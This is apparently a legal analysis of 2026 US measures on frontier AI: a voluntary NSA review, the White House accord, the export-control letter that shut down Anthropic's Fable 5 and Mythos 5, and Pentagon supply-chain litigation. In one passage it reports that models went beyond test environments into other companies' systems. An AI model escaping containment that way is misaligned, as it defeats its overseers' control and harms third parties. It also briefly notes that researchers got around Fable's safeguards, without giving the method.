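The smaller firms have a persuasive policy complaint, but they would struggle to win in court. The government needs only a rational reason to treat businesses differently, and having a limited number of cleared testers would probably qualify. A small developer would also have to show that it lost customers because officials reviewed a rival's model and not its own, which it could hardly do without knowing which models they had reviewed.

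A designation by the NSA could also be hard to challenge in court. *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) would not block review, because the NSA is an agency and its director, not the president, makes the decision. But under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a court can review an agency's action only if it settles rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A designation that imposes no duty seems to have no such effect. That would change if a department refused to buy any covered model that the government had not reviewed.

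The classified benchmark would then become central to the case. The closest precedent is probably *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, which the appeals court in Washington decided in 2014. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence against it, but not to see the classified evidence. An AI developer in the same position might learn that its model had passed the threshold but not what the threshold was.

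Some critics object less to the order's legal effects than to the idea of a secret safety program. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, argued in effect in Nolan's piece that rules meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies have read them. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the program so that outsiders can question its decisions. The NSA has an advantage in judging cyber weapons, but the order would not have prevented officials from publishing the procedure while keeping the tests classified.

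### The accord of September 29

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had gone beyond test environments, in some cases into other companies' systems. Trump responded with a second voluntary measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

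*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

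The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409 because it covers biology, chemistry and alignment, but it gives the government no part in the checks. The outside evaluator assesses a company's controls, which could mean trying thoroughly to defeat them or only confirming that staff followed the company's own procedures. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still decide how broad their own oversight should be.

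*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

A company that ignores the accord faces no stated consequences, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. The accord would be hard to enforce as a contract, because a contract normally requires each side to give something in return, and the government appears to have promised nothing. The terms are also too vague for a court to say exactly what a company owed, and no member of the public was a party to the accord.

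Laws against deception offer a better route. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and state attorneys general have similar powers. If a signatory advertised that independent evaluators had checked its model when none had, either could sue. The commission usually obtains an order to stop, and can fine the company if it breaks that order. Investors can also sue over false statements. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are already publicly traded, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Courts often dismiss such suits when the statement was a vague promise about the future, as most of the accord is. A company therefore faces more legal risk if it falsely claims to have kept its promise than if it breaks the promise without saying so.

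Executive Order 14434, issued the same day, concerns the term "super intelligence" and binds only federal agencies. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), and companies can call their products whatever they like. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), but only Congress can put one into a statute.

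### From invitation to expectation

Just Security argues that Trump had no lawful alternative to a voluntary scheme. That is right about the review itself, but he could have combined it with a modest reporting duty and chose not to. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was in force in June 2026, and he could have used it to demand the results of tests that developers had already run, much as Biden did.

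Others think the review is already less voluntary than it looks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" in private. Marcus, who supports stronger rules on AI, also believes Trump is regulating AI in practice while publicly denying it.

Federal purchasing is the easiest way to make a voluntary review a requirement. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter asked companies to respect voluntary limits on wage and price increases, then denied large federal contracts to those that did not. The appeals court in Washington upheld this in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), partly because nobody has a right to a government contract. A president could similarly tell agencies to buy covered models only from developers that had accepted a review. Courts have since become stricter, and several blocked Biden's vaccine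 mandate for federal contractors. But checking the security of software that agencies are about to install is much closer to the purpose of procurement law than vaccinating a supplier's workers. A review condition would probably survive a court challenge, though it would bind only companies that wanted the government's business.

Private expectations could have a similar effect. Once the largest developers routinely submit their models, a hospital or an insurer may ask why another developer did not. If criminals later used that developer's model in an attack, a victim's lawyer would ask the same question in court, where common practice in an industry is evidence of what reasonable care requires. So far this is only a plausible prediction. Customers can't insist on a review whose terms and results are secret, so the secrecy that critics dislike also slows the change they fear, in which submitting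 models becomes a requirement in practice.

A developer that came under direct pressure would have one promising defense, based on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not threaten companies with legal penalties to suppress speech they dislike. A developer could argue that the ruling also covers threats over an unreviewed model, but it would have to persuade a court that releasing the model was speech and prove that officials had made a threat rather than a request.

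### What a successor could end

A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409 on the first day in office. Officials could stop accepting models the same day, because the framework is not a rule and developers have no right to a review. Trump could also revoke the order, or instruct officials to change the threshold, the window or the partners.

Some measures related to the order would outlast it. CISA's directives to civilian agencies rest on a federal information security statute and last until the government withdraws them. The NSA could keep measuring the hacking skills of models it can buy or download, as part of its ordinary work. CAISI's agreements with developers do not depend on the order, and any nondisclosure contracts would continue under their own terms.

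The accord has no legal force, so a later president would have nothing to revoke. The six companies could keep or abandon their promises whether or not the president supports the accord. The administration could also drop the framework without telling the public, because it never published the text.

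## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power to make Anthropic restrict two models it had already released. He sent the company an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the department's regulations under it made the letter binding. The June order gave Lutnick no power over Anthropic, and he could have sent the same letter without it.

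### The letter, the shutdown and the return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and blocked many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected partners that used it for cyber defense.

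Officials soon learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could already do what Fable had done in the demonstration it reviewed.

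Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the main demand, which was that Anthropic get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In export law, a foreign person can be someone living in the United States on a work visa, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's engineers.

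Although Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models, Anthropic turned both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown also cut off the British government's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials three days later, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos to its foreign employees, or to organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US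 companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable as they were.

On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. By then Anthropic had strengthened the safeguard in question. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

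The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for their research. Much of this resembles the early access that Trump's June order invites. But Anthropic made these promises after the government had shut down the company's best product, so they are hard to call purely voluntary.

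The letter did not require Anthropic to run any tests. But the department can attach conditions to an export license, so it could in principle have licensed Fable on condition that Anthropic carry out specified evaluations. Such a condition is probably the closest that existing federal law comes to a compulsory test, and it would apply only to a developer that needed the license.

Ending the restrictions required even less procedure than ending a rule. Lutnick did not have to invite comments or justify the change, and he or a successor could reimpose the requirement with another letter.

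### The two provisions the letter cited

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a section of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, concerns the risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item.

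Congress wrote the ECRA section for technologies too new to appear on any control list. The section allows the department to impose interim controls, and it lists telling a person that an export needs a license as an example. That is a good answer to the complaint that the department improvised, but the section covers technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment.

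Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter whether his department had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later defended the decision before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said that the process for an is-informed letter differs from the one for a license, and that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

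The government has two further arguments. The first is that the public had some notice, because in 2018 the department asked for comments on a list of emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. The second is that an interim control would be of little use if the department had to complete a long consultation before imposing it. The second argument is better, since a general notice from 2018 had very little to do with a model like Mythos. But if calling a control "interim" lets the department skip the consultation, it is not clear when the department would ever have to hold one.

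The military-intelligence rule fits less well. It lets the department require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the risk has some factual basis, because these models are reportedly good at hacking. But Lutnick's requirement also covered a Canadian programmer and a British government tester, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

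Foreign intelligence services use front companies and borrowed identities, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. According to Semafor, officials also worried that Mythos had gone to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That would have justified restricting this partner and perhaps others like it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that earlier is-informed letters usually worked this way, requiring licenses to sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

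### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending it out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic's customers sent text to a server and got text back, but did not receive a copy of Fable.

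Rozenshtein considers what the controlled item might be. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. A foreign engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, if the model falls under the regulations at all. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own staff, whom the company needed to fix the problem.

Another possibility is that the models' individual answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a detailed answer about attack software might meet that definition. The user clearly receives the answer, so a transfer takes place. But Lutnick did not say which controlled items the models could help someone build, and he restricted the models themselves. A ban on particular outputs would still have let a Canadian lawyer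 use Fable to draft a contract.

The last and broadest theory is that mere access to the model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. In 2016 the department explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed to the other person. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Mayer Brown notes that when Lutnick sent the letter, the department's website still carried its earlier opinions that cloud computing is not an export.

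The department's most promising reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability abroad, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

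The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be a cheaper and more effective way to copy what matters. Even so, the argument covers only large-scale, systematic querying. It could support a license requirement for customers who behave like distillers, but it does little to explain why every foreign user needed a license.

A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. Opponents of the letter take the bill as a sign that the power does not yet exist, though courts are reluctant to draw conclusions from unenacted bills. The department's own later conduct is perhaps stronger evidence, since its November rule on overseas data centers requires licenses for the chips rather than for remote access.

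A separate export rule covers some services. It lets the department require licenses when Americans support foreign military intelligence, even if they export nothing. Using this rule would have avoided the question of what counts as an export, but the government would have needed a link to a military-intelligence user, so the rule could not have supported a ban on all foreigners.

If a court reached the question of ordinary customers, the department would probably lose, because under *Loper Bright* the court would not defer to the department's reading of the statute.

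### The exclusion for published software

The regulations do not cover published technology or software, meaning technology or software that anyone can obtain and is free to pass on. *Harvard Law Review* calls this exclusion a plausible defense for Anthropic, since Fable was on general sale. The defense is weak on its own because buying a subscription to Fable did not give anyone the software itself.

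The exclusion is a stronger argument when combined with the one about exports. Either using Fable doesn't transfer its technology to the user, in which case there was no export, or it does, and Anthropic had already made that technology available to any member of the public who paid. The government could reply that Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Fable's answers, so it never made the technology available without restrictions. That reply seems reasonable, but the department would first have to win the harder argument that access transfers technology. The exclusion doesn't help Anthropic with Mythos, which it offered only to chosen partners.

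The exclusion protects a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, so the department has the least power over the models that a foreign intelligence service can get most easily.

### What courts can review

Congress exempted the department's work under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter on judicial review. The letter's most obvious faults were its lack of reasons and evidence, but Anthropic therefore could not have asked a court to set it aside on those grounds.

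The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2022. The department had restricted exports to a Chinese yarn maker over allegations of forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not allow restrictions for that reason. Because ordinary judicial review was unavailable, it had to show that officials had violated a clear and mandatory limit on their power, and the court found the company unlikely to succeed. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* has since made such *ultra vires* claims even harder to win.

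This is awkward for a developer, whose best legal argument may not make the best claim. That access is not an export is persuasive as a reading of the regulations, but a judge could see it as an ordinary dispute over a definition, which is not enough for an *ultra vires* claim. Two other arguments come closer to the standard:

- ECRA requires notice and comment before the government identifies an emerging technology, and the department apparently held no such consultation on these models.
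- The section on emerging technologies also forbids the department to control anything that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts. That brings in the exemption for "informational materials" that helped TikTok in 2020, and a developer could say that a model's answers are exactly that.

Constitutional claims would survive as well, since the Supreme Court does not assume that Congress meant to close the courts to them. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get an export license before publishing encryption code online. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999, holding that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion to suppress speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The decision is no longer binding, but its reasoning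 would help a developer facing a license requirement with no stated standard. The government would reply that Bernstein wanted to publish his own writing, whereas Anthropic was selling a service.

Anthropic could also have made a due process claim based on *Ralls*, the Oregon wind farm decision. A court would probably have given Anthropic a chance to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but that might not have led to the return of its models.

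Finally, a developer could ignore the letter and argue in its defense that it had exported nothing. A willful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction. Given these penalties, an executive whose company has hundreds of millions of users is unlikely to test the meaning of "export" this way.

### Legion LegalTech's suit

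Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. The Next Web reported that the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

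Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The emergency powers claim included the argument about informational materials. The Administrative Procedure Act claim faced an obstacle in ECRA's exemption for functions exercised under it. Legion could have replied that a letter ECRA does not authorize is not a function "under" ECRA, but a judge might well have found this circular, since any plaintiff could then escape the exemption by alleging that the department had exceeded its authority.

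Legion at least had a good case for standing. It had lost access to a product it was paying for, and the license requirement directly covered its Canadian staff, so the government could not easily blame the loss on Anthropic's decision to cut everyone off.

Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

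Lifting the restrictions would not necessarily have ended the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List and told the court it did not expect to put him back on it for the same reasons. The Supreme Court unanimously let his suit continue because the government had failed to show that it would not repeat the conduct he complained of. Four days before lifting the controls, Lutnick had told Anthropic that he might adjust them again, which would have helped Legion. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to spend money on a precedent for the rest of the industry.

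HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may bring a company faster and better results than suing. That is sound advice for a company whose model is offline, since Anthropic got Fable back in 19 days. But if every developer follows it, a court may never decide whether the department has this power.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general launch but limited the release at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that begins "Bad news". The administration approved a wider launch on July 8.

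There is no public sign that OpenAI received a letter like the one Anthropic received. The request also could not have been based on Trump's June order, because the order is voluntary and its framework was still unfinished. Legally, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI very likely had. But the company was also helping to shape the new framework, and described the limited release as a short-term step toward a repeatable process for later models. It may have thought a 12-day delay was worth accepting for some influence over the rules.

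Officials may also have been choosing who got early access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both developers had previously chosen their own partners. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

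For a few days in June, the government had formal control over access to Mythos, because Anthropic needed a license to share it with foreign staff at any organization not on Lutnick's list. That control ended on June 30. If CNBC's sources were right, officials were still choosing partners in July without a license requirement. Dictating the partners outright would go beyond the June order, which calls for a joint choice.

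In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of Trump's task force on "super intelligence", made the threat explicit. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. Michael cannot issue a license requirement himself, because that power belongs to the Commerce Department. But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model for review now has to consider that the government might use these tools against it if it declines.

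His remark could give a developer limited help in court. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and a letter sent to punish a company for being uncooperative would have a different purpose. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Secretary's stated reason was a pretext. But that decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose protection ECRA removes here. A developer would probably have to claim instead that officials were retaliating against its speech, and declining a test is not obviously speech.

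### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics on the left and right argue that these events amount to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress says Trump now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an “FDA For AI”* (2026). He thinks it may be worse than formal licensing, since a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration must work within limits set by Congress, give reasons and hear appeals.

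In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), his colleague Frazier similarly objects that the public learned of the order from Anthropic, that the industry had no warning that export law might apply, and that other developers with similar models received no letter. The last point is particularly damaging because Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found. If that is right, the letter did very little to reduce the danger.

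The White House's denial is formally correct. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and no developer has needed a license under Lutnick's letter since June 30. Releasing a powerful model without telling anyone would not in itself break federal law today.

The administration also had a serious argument for acting quickly. According to Sacks, officials believed that a tool for cyberattacks was publicly available and that its maker would not withdraw it. Writing a regulation takes months, and a detailed public explanation could have shown attackers what to try. Among the critics, the Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute.

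Urgency can justify the sudden stop better than it can justify the failure to state a standard afterward. Once Anthropic had fixed the weakness, officials could have said what standard Fable had failed to meet without publishing the technique. Without a standard, other developers cannot tell whether their own safeguards are good enough.

"Licensing" is still a slightly misleading word for this, because passing the voluntary review doesn't assure a developer that it may go ahead, as a license would. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and it received the letter three days after releasing the model. Londoño reads the episode as a warning to companies that avoid the tests, but it also suggests that taking part offers little protection, at least when a developer refuses a later request to withdraw its model.

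## The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in court

No judge ruled on the June export-control letter, but by then Anthropic was already suing over an earlier dispute about terms of use rather than testing. Its contracts barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a new term allowing all lawful uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026, to accept. It refused, and within a week the government had banned its products and labeled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

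### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

At a meeting with Anthropic on February 24, Hegseth threatened to cut the company off from government work. He also threatened to invoke the DPA, treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the DPA threat only as a proposal. There is no sign that Hegseth carried it out.

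Hegseth's threat fits the power over priority orders in section 101 of the act, which lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and perform it ahead of its other work. Section 705, which Biden used for his reporting duty, would not have helped Hegseth because it covers information and he wanted a service.

The government could have argued that it was asking for a product Anthropic already sold, and that section 101 covers any company capable of doing the work. Anthropic's best answer was in the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The government would have replied that the phrase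 covers matters like price and delivery, and could also have had the department override the objection.

An order to retrain Claude so that it refused less would have been harder to defend, because the Pentagon would have been demanding a product that did not exist. A president who tried to use section 101 for testing would face the same problem. A priority order might put government testers ahead of other customers for a model already on sale, but a developer does not yet supply an unreleased model to anyone, and it does not normally sell evaluations of its own products. Neither court had to decide how far section 101 reaches.

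### Two designations under two laws

In a Truth Social post on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Neither post cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine point out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026).

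On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, which gave the Pentagon's measures their legal authority. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
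| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not in the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27, 2026 | Lost on September 25, 2026 |

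Under either law, the Pentagon can keep a supplier out of certain contracts and subcontracts, but only after finding in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law lets it stop a company from selling to the public.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin considered Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation together and found that all three were unconstitutional retaliation for speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

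Most of the evidence came from officials. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The memo behind the designation said the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. This made it hard to believe that the restrictions alone had caused the alarm.

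The government argued that if speech had been the problem, officials would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Lin took the continued talks as a sign that officials would have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public. The Pentagon may simply have wanted the product badly, but Lin's interpretation fits the timing, because the punishment came one day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement explaining the refusal.

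Lin also found that the designation violated section 3252 itself. In her reading, the law is aimed at covert sabotage, and a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an "adversary". The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo dated March 2, one working day after Hegseth had announced the result. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote the memo, although Pentagon regulations gave the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon claimed in the file that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any.

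The government also changed its reasons for the designation. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government instead cited the risk that the company might poison a future version. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

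The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. It asked Lin to disregard that part of his post, arguing that he could not have meant something he had no power to order. She refused, and held that the ban was a final agency action that a court could review, because it came from the secretary, took effect at once and restricted what companies could do. Her ruling should help other developers challenge commands that a regulator issues on social media and later calls informal.

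Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the naval shipyard case, to reject the company's statutory arguments, and she found its other arguments insufficient. The loss had little practical effect, because she could still act against the agencies that had carried out Trump's order. An agency may impose a sanction only if the law authorizes it, and Lin ruled on this ground against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department.

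### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been skeptical of Anthropic from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk while the case continued. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In June, the Pentagon reviewed the designation at Anthropic's request and kept it, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

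The final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went against the company by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing overseas operation. This left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it.

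The main legal question was whether a "supply chain risk" under the 2018 act requires bad intent. The majority said it does not, and considered what Anthropic does rather than why. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the opinion's definition of "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, a supplier manipulates its software when it openly limits what the software will do.

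Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She concluded from the text and the legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to be a risk. The majority has a fair textual point, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs in the definition. But Henderson's reading seems better overall, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and few people would describe a published contract term that way.

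Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that the Pentagon had not retaliated against the company, because it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found no due process violation, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to respond.

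### Why the courts disagreed

Part of the difference comes from the statutes, because an American company fits the term "any person" much more easily than "adversary". Lin was also judging broader measures, including a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, that went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

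But the judges also disagreed about the same events. The appeals court counted Claude's refusals of government requests against Anthropic. Lin noted that the 2025 incident the government relied on involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court stressed the doubts over the overseas operation, whereas Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

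Both rulings can stand together for now. Under the 2018 act, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its information systems and from contractors' work on them. Agencies that Lin ruled against may not carry out Trump's ban, though they can still choose another supplier for lawful reasons. Military contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s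 Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government had separately appealed Lin's preliminary order of March 26 to the federal appeals court in California. At both sides' request, that court put the appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

### If the dispute were about a test

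If a developer refuses to let the Pentagon test a model before installing it, the Pentagon can decline to buy the model, and neither ruling prevents that. If the Pentagon also wants to keep contractors from using the model in their work for the military, the September ruling helps it considerably. The developer's reasons for refusing would not matter, and officials could say that they do not know whether the model will work as intended. The developer would answer that the 2018 act covers the risk that someone manipulates a product, and that refusing a test is not manipulation.

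The appeals court's reading matters more for future cases than Lin's, because every challenge under the 2018 act has to go to that court and a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Even so, the majority interpreted the statute for itself and deferred only to the Pentagon's assessment of the danger. A president who claimed that an old security law authorized compulsory testing could therefore expect some deference on how dangerous a model is, but much less on whether the law covers testing.

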